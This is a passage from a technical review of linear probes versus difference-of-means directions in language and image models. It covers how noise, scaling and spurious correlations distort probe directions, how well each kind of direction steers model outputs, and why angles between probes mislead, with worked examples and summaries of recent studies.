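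The first reason is feature scaling. If every value of one coordinate is multiplied by 10, its entry in Δμ also grows tenfold, but its weight in a logistic regression without a penalty shrinks to a tenth, which keeps the scores the same. If Δμ and w both point along (1, 1), then after the first coordinate is multiplied by 10, Δμ points along (10, 1) and w along (0.1, 1). The angle between them grows from 0 to 79 degrees, although every text's score, and therefore the AUROC, is unchanged.

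Scaling also magnifies small errors. Pahde and colleagues multiplied the signal coordinate of a toy dataset by 1,000. Suppose that before scaling, the signal lies along (1, 0) and the fitted weights are (1, 0.05), an error of 3 degrees. After scaling, the weights are (0.001, 0.05), an error of 89 degrees. Standardizing the coordinates before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers commonly omit this step.

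The second distortion is noise rotation. The signal again lies along (1, 0), and both coordinates have independent noise of variance σ². Pahde and colleagues add a further source of noise with variance 1 along a line at an angle τ to the second axis. Among weight vectors of the form (1, w₂), all of which have the same gap between classes, the one with the least noise has

w₂ = −(sin τ cos τ)/(σ² + cos² τ)

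At τ = 45° and σ² = 1/18, this gives −0.9, which is the worked example at a different scale. The tilt disappears when the extra noise is parallel or perpendicular to the signal, but in between it can exceed 42 degrees. With the same σ², turning the noise to about 77 degrees tilts the probe by 64 degrees. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) because noise unrelated to the label averages out. Pahde and colleagues also prove that less noise with the same gap raises the expected likelihood in logistic regression, so training favors the tilted weights.

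The tilt can lead to false conclusions about a network. In one toy test, the classifier has the weights (1, −1) and the concept moves activations along (1, 1). The concept should not affect the classifier's score, since 1 − 1 = 0. If noise tilted the concept's probe to (1, 0.2), the same calculation would give 0.8, as if the concept raised the score. Pahde and colleagues found that the sensitivity measured with a filter depended on the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity measured with the difference of means stayed at zero.

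They then tested image networks with concepts they could control. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part. For each picture, they defined the true concept direction as the change in activation when the concept was added or removed. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The support vector machine was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

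The comparison of angles favors the difference of means almost by definition, because the "true direction" is itself a difference between activations. Pahde and colleagues got more independent evidence by fine-tuning the networks with a penalty for relying on an artifact's direction. Before this correction, 62% of the relevance that an attribution method assigned to VGG16's input fell on the inserted timestamp. Correcting with the difference of means reduced that share to 26%, while correcting with four kinds of classifier weights left it between 54% and 60%. In ResNet-18, the share fell only from 30% to 28% or 29%, whichever direction they used. A more accurate pattern can therefore make a large practical difference, but it doesn't always. For detecting whether a concept is present, Pahde and colleagues say the filter may be the better choice.

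### Fewer examples than dimensions

The worked example uses the exact covariance. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, the classes are usually perfectly separable, and the fitted direction can depend on only a few examples.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes. Once the weights separate the examples, doubling the weights and the bias makes every correct label more probable, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all the remaining error. Under gradient descent, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe with a penalty approaches the same direction as the penalty shrinks to zero.

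Suppose a dataset has two positive examples, (1, 1) and (5, −1), and two negative examples, (−1, −1) and (−5, 1). The class averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so Δμ points along (1, 0). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), 45 degrees away from Δμ, because it is determined by the two examples closest to the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two could move much further out without changing it.

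In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regressions on the image network ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of objects, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without. Every training set was perfectly separable. They point out that switching to another optimizer, such as Adam, gives noticeably different directions, even though both probes can fit the same data perfectly.

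The linear discriminant has a related weakness when examples are few. The examples of a class then don't vary at all in many directions, and the formula treats these directions as free of noise. Sadeghi and Becker show that as the constant added to the diagonal shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes. The directions without variation seem free of noise only because the sample is small, and new texts will vary along them too.

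Averages also have sampling error. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and each class has 50 examples. Each entry of the estimated Δμ then has an error with variance 2/50, and the error vector is about 12.8 long. If the true Δμ had the same length, the estimate would typically be 45 degrees off, even though the classes would be almost perfectly separable. With 5,000 examples per class, the angle would fall to about 6 degrees. These figures are only illustrative, because noise in real activations is correlated and uneven. Still, we should also check whether a difference of means from a small dataset is stable.

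### Labels that correlate with something else

Noise cancellation can turn a probe away from the direction in which activations change, even when the dataset is perfectly balanced. If the dataset is poorly balanced, the probe can also learn a feature that merely accompanies the concept, such as the prompt format in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much accuracy a probe can get from such features. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe, ran it on pictures without the object, and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing the object. For a horse probe, these might be pictures of empty fields. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the ordinary negative examples, so none of its training pictures contained the object. On pictures with and without the real object, the second probe was right 74% of the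 time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The accuracy figures show that a probe can detect an object fairly well without having been trained on it. The cosine is weaker evidence, because the researchers used the first probe to choose the second one's training pictures. Pictures that the first probe scores highly tend to lie in its direction, so a second probe trained on them would partly recover that direction. We would therefore expect a high cosine even if the first probe had learned only the object.

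The difference of means does not solve this problem. Suppose harm moves a prompt's activation by (2, 0) and phrasing the prompt as a question moves it by (0, 3). If 90% of the harmful training prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are questions, then the difference of means is

Δμ = (2, 0.8 × 3) = (2, 2.4)

This is 50 degrees from the direction of harm. Collecting more data with the same imbalance would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. If questions made up the same share of both classes, the effect of phrasing would cancel out and Δμ would be (2, 0).

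In this example, the probe is closer to the direction of harm than the difference of means is. Suppose each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 1. Because 10% of the prompts in each class are exceptions to the trend, the phrasing adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 3² = 0.81 to the variance of the second coordinate within each class. The discriminant divides by this larger variance, which gives (2, 2.4/1.81) ≈ (2, 1.33), 34 degrees from the direction of harm. If every harmful prompt were a question and no harmless one were, the phrasing would add no variance within either class, and both methods would give (2, 3).

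The accuracy of a difference of means therefore depends on which examples are compared. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state that the difference of means estimates the concept direction if the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. To get a direction for picture backgrounds before their training experiments, they placed the same 64 birds on both land and water, so that everything about the bird cancels in the difference. For language models, the equivalent would be pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, but changing whether a text is harmful or deceptive without changing anything else is much harder than replacing a background.

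### What the pattern leaves open

Even a perfect pattern direction shows only how activations differ, not what the language model does with the difference. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions encoding and decoding models support. An encoding model, such as the difference of means, describes how measurements change with a condition, while a decoding model, such as a probe, predicts the condition from the measurements. They write about brains, but state that their rules apply to any encoding or decoding model trained on experimental data.

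The interpretation of an encoding model depends on whether the condition comes before or after the measurement. If experimenters randomly assign a stimulus, the stimulus must have caused any difference in measurements between conditions. A label that describes a language model's input, such as whether researchers inserted a false statement, is like the assigned stimulus. If an activation coordinate differs between labels, it responds to the text, provided the texts don't differ systematically in any other way. That coordinate may still have no effect on the model's output.

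If the condition is a later response, a measurement can differ with the response without causing it. Weichwald and colleagues give the structure X₂ ← X₁ → R, in which X₁ causes both the response R and the measurement X₂, so both measurements differ with R. Suppose X₁ is a coordinate that makes a language model refuse requests, and X₂ is a copy that later layers don't use. Both would have large entries in Δμ if researchers compared refusals with other responses. Adding Δμ to the activations would change refusals only through X₁, because changing X₂ has no effect on later layers.

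A probe would not reliably identify causes either. If X₁ affects the response only through X₂, it is a cause, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the probe has X₂, so the best probe could give it no weight. Conversely, a coordinate with no effect on the response can improve the prediction by cancelling noise, as the second coordinate did in the worked example.

Weichwald and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two kinds of model are more informative together. If a measurement differs between stimuli but doesn't improve a prediction based on the other measurements, the stimulus affects it only through some of those others. The variant with Δμ = (2, 1.8) fits this description, because its second coordinate behaves like a noisy copy of the first. If a measurement doesn't differ between stimuli but does improve the prediction, it either influences other measurements or shares a cause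 with them. Weichwald and colleagues say such a measurement provides "brain state context" and object to treating its weight as an error.

Encoding models can also rule out causes, because a measurement that is statistically independent of the response cannot be one of its causes unless causal effects cancel exactly. A zero in Δμ is weaker evidence than independence, since a coordinate's average can stay the same while its spread or its correlation with other coordinates changes. Showing that a coordinate does cause the response requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation.

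## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer it best?

In most experiments that compare detection and steering, the direction that best separates labeled examples changes a model's output less than a direction closer to the difference of means, Δμ. The size of the gap depends on the concept, the layer and the texts used to find the direction. In one case, probes detected a property well but no direction steered it reliably.

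### The first comparisons

Inference-time intervention, introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that they compared several directions to add at those heads, and that Δμ, the difference between the class means, clearly outperformed the probes' own weight vectors. Marks and Tegmark (2024) got a similar result with true and false statements. In Llama-2-7B, Δμ classified the statements less accurately than logistic regression, but in their steering tests it had the largest effect on the model's answers about whether a statement was true. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that Δμ and probe weights could detect concepts equally well and still differ as steering vectors.

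These studies compared fixed directions at a chosen strength, which leaves open whether a direction between the probe and Δμ would steer better than either. A direction can also appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

### From the probe to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems. They computed a series of directions that runs from the linear discriminant to Δμ:

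w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ is the constant added to the diagonal of the within-class covariance. At λ = 0 the formula gives the linear discriminant. As λ grows, it swamps the covariance and the direction approaches Δμ. In the earlier worked example, with Δμ = (2, 0), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9):

| λ | Direction | Angle from Δμ | AUROC | Part of a unit push that lies along Δμ |
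|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 0.9994 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 24° | 0.988 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 5° | 0.936 | 0.997 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.921 | 1 |

If only the part of a push that lies along Δμ changes the output, then steering improves down the table while classification gets worse.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 1 in the example. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from half of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of true and false answers. On the other half, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they computed the directions from Yelp reviews. They then gave the model the first 24 words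 of another review, followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how far steering shifted the model's prediction of the next word toward eight positive words and away from eight negative ones.

They compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They measured this by how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. They allowed a divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept, which is roughly the effect of changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 53%.

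In all six combinations of model and concept, classification worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, and no direction clearly steered better than Δμ. The gap between detection and steering was widest in Gemma, where Δμ for truthfulness still steered the model even though its AUROC of 0.60 would make it nearly useless as a monitor.

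The last column of the table assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ matters, and this assumption predicts most of these results. If it holds, a direction's effect relative to Δμ should equal its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along it for the same side effect. Near the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the model could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted effects at τ, 10τ and 100τ were 38%, 74% and 96% of Δμ's effect, and the measured effects were 21%, 74% and 100%. The prediction was too low for Gemma and for some of the sentiment directions, so a push perpendicular to Δμ can also steer.

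### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as Δμ. Directions between these probes and Δμ steered better. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best of these directions using half of the test reviews, and on the other half it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ.

Most of this exception came from a mismatch in the texts. The probe had read the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at τ also steered much less well:

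| Concept and model | Best probe's AUROC | Steering at τ relative to Δμ, different texts | Steering at τ relative to Δμ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

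The AUROCs are for the original texts. The 130% for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker Δμ. To match the texts for truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction to answer literally and only when certain, which reduced the effect of Δμ in Gemma by two thirds. Even then, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were. Whether the probe or the difference of means steers better can therefore depend on the prompt, but this ordering of the best steering directions and best probes is much more stable.

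That order also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ did not steer truthfulness at all. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation toward the direction instead of adding the direction to it. The order held in all four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

The steering effect of Δμ varied far more between layers than probe performance did. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering along Δμ improved the true answer's log-likelihood margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. The permitted side effect differed between layers, so the two effects are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fortyfold drop. Sentiment steering in Llama, by contrast, was strongest in the second half of the network.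 Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy would have missed both patterns.

These results apply to directions computed from a formula. Logistic regression trained on few examples can find a different direction, as the previous section explained. A larger margin also does not necessarily change which answer the model gives, and a side effect that is small when the model predicts the next token of a Wikipedia sentence could build up over a long response.

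### When an average of probes steers well

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. The study gave models a system prompt, which normally comes from the developer, and a user message that conflicted with it. For example, the system prompt might specify JSON, a data format, and the user message plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

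The activations at the end of the prompt nevertheless predicted which instruction the model would follow. Averaged over the two outcomes, the linear discriminant was right 97% of the time, logistic regression 92% and Δμ 81%. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts was right 80% of the time, so Δμ added almost nothing to that information, while the discriminant added a lot. The three directions were nearly orthogonal. The average absolute cosine between Δμ and the discriminant was 0.02.

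The steering direction was the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict. Adding it at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. With the discriminant, compliance reached only 15.6%, and the steering caused refusals and repetition.

These percentages count only coherent responses, because an automatic check can misclassify broken text as compliance. In one setting, 27.6% of responses passed the check although 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops. But excluding broken text can hide how common it is. If 900 of 1,000 responses were loops and 60 of the other 100 complied, the score would be 60%. The score is therefore informative only alongside the share of responses that remain coherent. Incoherence became a serious problem at strengths somewhat higher than the team's best setting.

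Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with the discriminant, not with Δμ. They call the discriminant a "mass-mean" direction, a name that other papers use for Δμ, so their result is easy to misread as a failure of Δμ. The discriminant's failure agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions at the far probe end barely steered truthfulness. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a constant of only 0.000001 to the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01 in the same model two layers later, so this constant corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.0001τ, beyond the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's range.

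The new finding is that averaging the four probes steers the model better than using any one of them. At a strength of 5, the separate probes produced 11% to 26% compliance, while their average produced 39.5%. Averaging probably helps because each probe combines a component shared by all the conflicts with details specific to its own. Suppose each of four unit vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction, and the remainders are perpendicular to one another. Their average then has a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction, because averaging shrinks the remainders but not the shared part. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together did worse than the average, although it pointed in a similar direction. According to the team, the conflicts with the largest activation differences dominated it.

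The gain was also uneven. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which instruction is in the system prompt. Compliance exceeded 65% in six of the eight versions, but steering did almost nothing in the other two. The check also counted some failures as successes. For example, when the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past, one steered response was entirely in the future tense. The check counted it as present because it contained no past-tense verbs.

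### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Tests on behaviors closer to safety work gave mixed results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* covers deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that the stakes are high in Llama-3.1-8B. On texts unlike the training data, logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.77. Δμ computed from the last token detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of 0.88.

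In the main steering test, the researchers steered the model while it processed a transcript that did not show the behavior, asked it whether the behavior was present, and measured the shift from "no" to "yes". A score of 0 means no shift, and 1 means a shift as large as the normal difference between transcripts without and with the behavior. On real conversations with low stakes, Δμ scored 1.34 at the highest steering strength, compared with 0.68 for the direction from an attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. Δμ also scored highest for deception.

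Part of this advantage may come from how the study set the strengths. A strength of 1 is meant to move the average activation without the behavior onto the average with it, which only a push along Δμ can do. A push along any other direction can close the gap only in that direction's score, which takes a shorter vector. In the worked example, closing the gap along the probe direction means adding (1.1, −1.0), which moves the activation only 55% of the way along Δμ. In general, this fraction is the square of the cosine between the probe direction and Δμ, so at the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured, it would be 6% to 21%. Their comparison at equal side effects doesn't have this bias.

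The order changed for sycophancy. The attention probe's direction shifted the model's answers steadily, from −1.28 at the most negative strength to 0.77 at the most positive. Δμ had erratic effects, and logistic regression had almost none. The training data may explain this. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the last word, such as the name of a country. Δμ and logistic regression used an average over all the words in the reply, which dilutes the difference, while the attention probe had learned to focus on the word that differed. The researchers did not steer with the last-token Δμ, which had detected sycophancy best, so the reversal may come from the choice of tokens rather than from the two methods.

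A second test had the model write its own replies under steering, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated them from 1 to 10. The two tests often disagreed. Steering toward high stakes changed the model's answers about real conversations but hardly changed what it wrote. For sycophancy, steering with Δμ at a strength of 1 made the model much less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, with a score of −0.92, but raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies to math questions from about 1 to 9.4. The coherence of those replies was 4.2, compared with 9.2 at half that strength. Each rating is an average over just 24 replies, and nobody compared the ratings with human judgments. Still, a shift in how a model classifies text is poor evidence of a shift in how it behaves.

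For high stakes and sycophancy, detection also worked best at later layers (20 and 19) than steering did (6 to 10). The study chose both sets of layers using Δμ, which may disadvantage the other directions. It tested only whether steering can produce an unwanted behavior. Safety applications usually need to suppress one, and suppression may not work equally well.

### A correctness signal that does not steer

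A model may also contain a clear signal that no one can use to improve its output. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier position.

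Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They performed above chance early in the search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The team then steered with three kinds of direction: probe weights, Δμ, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position in the search, and strength.

None of these helped consistently. In the tests on attention heads, Δμ and the optimized vector each corrected 5 of 256 answers at their best settings, but Δμ made 4 correct answers wrong and the optimized vector made 3 wrong. Adding probe directions at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. A sample of 256 is too small to rule out an improvement of one percentage point, but large enough to rule out effects about as large as those on sentiment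 or instruction following. The failure of the optimized vectors matters most, because it suggests that the problem wasn't just a poor choice between the probe and Δμ.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is that a signal that the search is going well doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next, so strengthening it can't supply that step. Sentiment is different because the model can already produce many positive words, and steering only has to make them more likely.

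The team also used probes to predict whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers, but the labels for this may contain errors. The paper gives 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be limited to this example. The labels for final answers are more reliable, since checking them only requires evaluating an expression.

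### Adding a probe direction in the right space

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that a probe direction is the wrong kind of object to add to an activation. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, while a probe direction is a set of weights that turns an activation into a score. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so a program can add either one to an activation, but adding a probe direction is like adding a price per kilogram to a number of kilograms. This is why, in the previous section's scaling example, when a coordinate grows tenfold, a difference between activations grows with it but the probe's weight shrinks to a tenth.

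Their method, dual steering, applies to the last activation h, which the model converts directly into probabilities. Each token y has a fixed vector u_y, and its probability is proportional to e^(h·u_y). The token vectors multiply h in the same way that a probe direction does, so a probe direction can sensibly be added to an average of token vectors. Dual steering therefore works in three steps:

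1. Compute the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities: φ(h) = Σ P(y)u_y.
2. Add a multiple of the probe direction to this average: φ(h) + tw.
3. Find the activation h′ whose own average equals the result, so that φ(h′) = φ(h) + tw.

For a small step, this is the same as multiplying w by the inverse covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities, if that inverse exists. The direction of the push therefore changes from one text to the next.

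Park and colleagues prove that dual steering finds the activation that changes the output probabilities least among all those with a given probe score, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. A small example based on one of theirs shows the difference. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with one of three tokens, whose vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.8, 1) for "friend". The probe direction for female words is (1, 0), and the activation starts at (−2, 0.88).

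| | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (−2, 0.88) | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Adding 4 times the probe direction | (2, 0.88) | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Dual steering to the same probe score | (2, −0.32) | 8% | 62% | 30% |

Ordinary steering makes "friend" the most likely word, because the vector for "friend" also has a large first coordinate. Dual steering lowers the second coordinate to compensate, so probability moves only from "father" to "mother".

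Park and colleagues observed the same pattern in Gemma-3-4B when they steered it toward third-person verbs after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering shifted a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" during the transition, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In an image-retrieval model, ordinary steering from "cat" to "dog" temporarily ranked a picture showing both animals first, and dual steering did not.

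The proof assumes that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every activation. If a probe has learned a surface cue instead, dual steering will change that cue just as cleanly. The method also needs activations that define probabilities directly, and those in the middle layers, where most steering takes place, don't. Δμ is already a difference between activations, so it can be added to an activation without conversion, but it may still change other concepts.

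### Moving directions between models

The difference between weights and displacements also determines how to transfer a direction to another model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models using neutral text, without concept labels. They transferred Δμ from model A to model B with the map from A to B. To transfer a probe from A to B, they used the map from B to A, which in effect translates B's activations into A's and then applies A's probe.

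Moving a probe into another model with the rule for steering vectors can ruin it. Probes moved into Gemma this way kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule for probes, they kept 81% to 91% for truthfulness and sentiment across all pairs of models. Steering transferred less reliably. The imported Δμ had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own, and in 11 of 12 comparisons this share was smaller than the share the probe kept.

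Some of that difference comes from the AUROC scale. Near an AUROC of 1, a probe can lose a third of the separation between its scores and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and by that measure they did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. Nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The result suggests that developers could carry a probe over to a new model as a starting point for monitoring without relabeling data, although the lost separation would reduce recall at a strict alarm threshold.

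In two of the transfers, a direction nearly perpendicular to the model's own still steered it well. The sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's Δμ, but they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own direction did. Gemma's Δμ seems to consist mostly of components unrelated to sentiment, which the imported directions did not share.

### Predicting where steering will work

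Steering by Δμ is itself unreliable. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, cite earlier findings that its effect varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and can weaken when the data change. They looked for a statistic that predicts the effect before running the steered model. They tested six models from three families on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they computed Δμ from half of the examples and used the other half to measure how quickly the preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength.

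The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of Δμ divided by the total variance in the two classes:

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates within one class. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation in that effect. The average cosine between Δμ and the differences within individual pairs of examples predicted the effect nearly as well.

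The ratio measures how well the classes separate, but it is not interchangeable with probe accuracy. In the worked example, Δμ has a squared length of 4 and the four variances add up to 4, so the ratio is 1. If the covariance between the coordinates were 0 instead of 0.9, the ratio would still be 1, but the AUROC of the best probe would fall from 0.9994 to 0.921. A probe gains accuracy by cancelling noise, which the ratio does not measure.

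Bhattarai and Alhanai tested an explanation on artificial activations in which they had set the concept's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely Δμ matched that direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features. A low ratio therefore probably means that the examples are too noisy for Δμ to recover the right direction. In the real models, though, the evidence is only a correlation with preferences in multiple-choice questions. The tests did not measure whether the steered models still wrote fluent text or did other tasks well.

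### Using a probe to decide when to steer

A probe can reduce the side effects of steering even if its own direction steers poorly. Sadeghi and Becker computed a Δμ for "unknown" from 4,000 factual questions by comparing questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts with the rest. Steering along it made the models say "I don't know" more often. The share of inconsistent wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increase was only 2 to 5 points when the models consistently gave the same wrong answer, so steering had little effect on confident errors. It also replaced some correct answers with "I don't know", including 7% of Llama's.

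They then steered the model only on questions that a probe had flagged before the model answered. This caught more of the inconsistent errors in all three models than steering more gently on every question, for the same loss of correct answers: 29% versus 25% in Llama, 25% versus 12% in Qwen and 17% versus 15% in Gemma. The probe wasn't essential, since flagging questions by how uncertain the model was about the first token of its answer worked better than the probe in Llama, though worse in Qwen.

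## What does the angle between two probe directions show?

The ordinary angle between two probe directions is a poor guide to how a model relates two concepts, though researchers often use it for this, for example to test whether a model represents truth in arithmetic and truth in history in the same way. Two probes can point in nearly opposite directions and still give almost the same scores, and two concepts that change activations in perpendicular directions can have nearly opposite probes. A cosine weighted by the data covariance measures how similar the probes' scores are, but it doesn't show the directions in which the concepts change activations either.

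### Two misleading angles

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. One probe has the direction (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their Euclidean cosine is

(1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = −0.8

which is an angle of 143 degrees. But the second coordinate barely varies, so the weights of 3 and −3 hardly affect the scores. The variance of each score is 1 + 9 × 0.0001 = 1.0009, and the covariance of the two scores is 1 − 9 × 0.0001 = 0.9991. Their correlation is therefore 0.9991/1.0009 ≈ 0.998, and the two probes rank texts almost identically.

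This correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine. For probes w_A and w_B and data with covariance Σ, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The numerator is the covariance of the two scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The correlation therefore depends on the data as well as the probes. If the second coordinate had a standard deviation of 1/3, the same two probes' scores would be uncorrelated, and if it had a standard deviation of 1, their correlation would be −0.8. Two probes that agree on their training data can therefore disagree after a distribution shift.

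The other example uses the covariance from the section on noise cancellation, Σ_W = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Concept A moves activations by (2, 0) and concept B moves them by (0, 2), so the two concepts are on perpendicular axes. A researcher trains a probe for each concept on texts in which the other concept doesn't vary. Each probe then uses the other concept's coordinate to cancel noise:

w_A ∝ (1, −0.9) and w_B ∝ (−0.9, 1)

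Their Euclidean cosine is −1.8/1.81 ≈ −0.994, an angle of 174 degrees. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents B as the opposite of A.

The angle does predict what happens when the researcher runs probe A on concept B's texts. Adding concept B changes probe A's score by −0.9 × 2 = −1.8, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.436. The AUROC is 0.002, so probe A ranks the texts almost perfectly backwards. The Mahalanobis cosine on these texts is −0.98, which correctly describes the scores but does not show that the concepts are on perpendicular axes.

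The angle also depends on what else varies in the training texts. If each concept appeared in half of the texts, independently of the other, it would act as additional noise in training the other concept's probe. The directions would become (2, −0.9) and (−0.9, 2), with a cosine of −0.75, even though the model had not changed.

### Changing the basis

A basis is the set of axes used to describe the activations. In the first example, we could multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 100 and divide each probe's second weight by 100. The probes become (1, 0.03) and (1, −0.03). Every score stays the same, as in the earlier scaling example, so no classification changes. But the cosine between the probes rises from −0.8 to 0.998.

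The cosine of the angle between the two directions now equals the correlation between their scores, because both coordinates have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Transforming data this way is called whitening.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix T turns each activation h into Th, a steering vector v becomes Tv, but a probe direction w must become (T⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. Adding the steering vector then changes the probe's score by the same amount as before, w·v. The cosine between two probes or between two steering vectors generally changes, unless T only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space.

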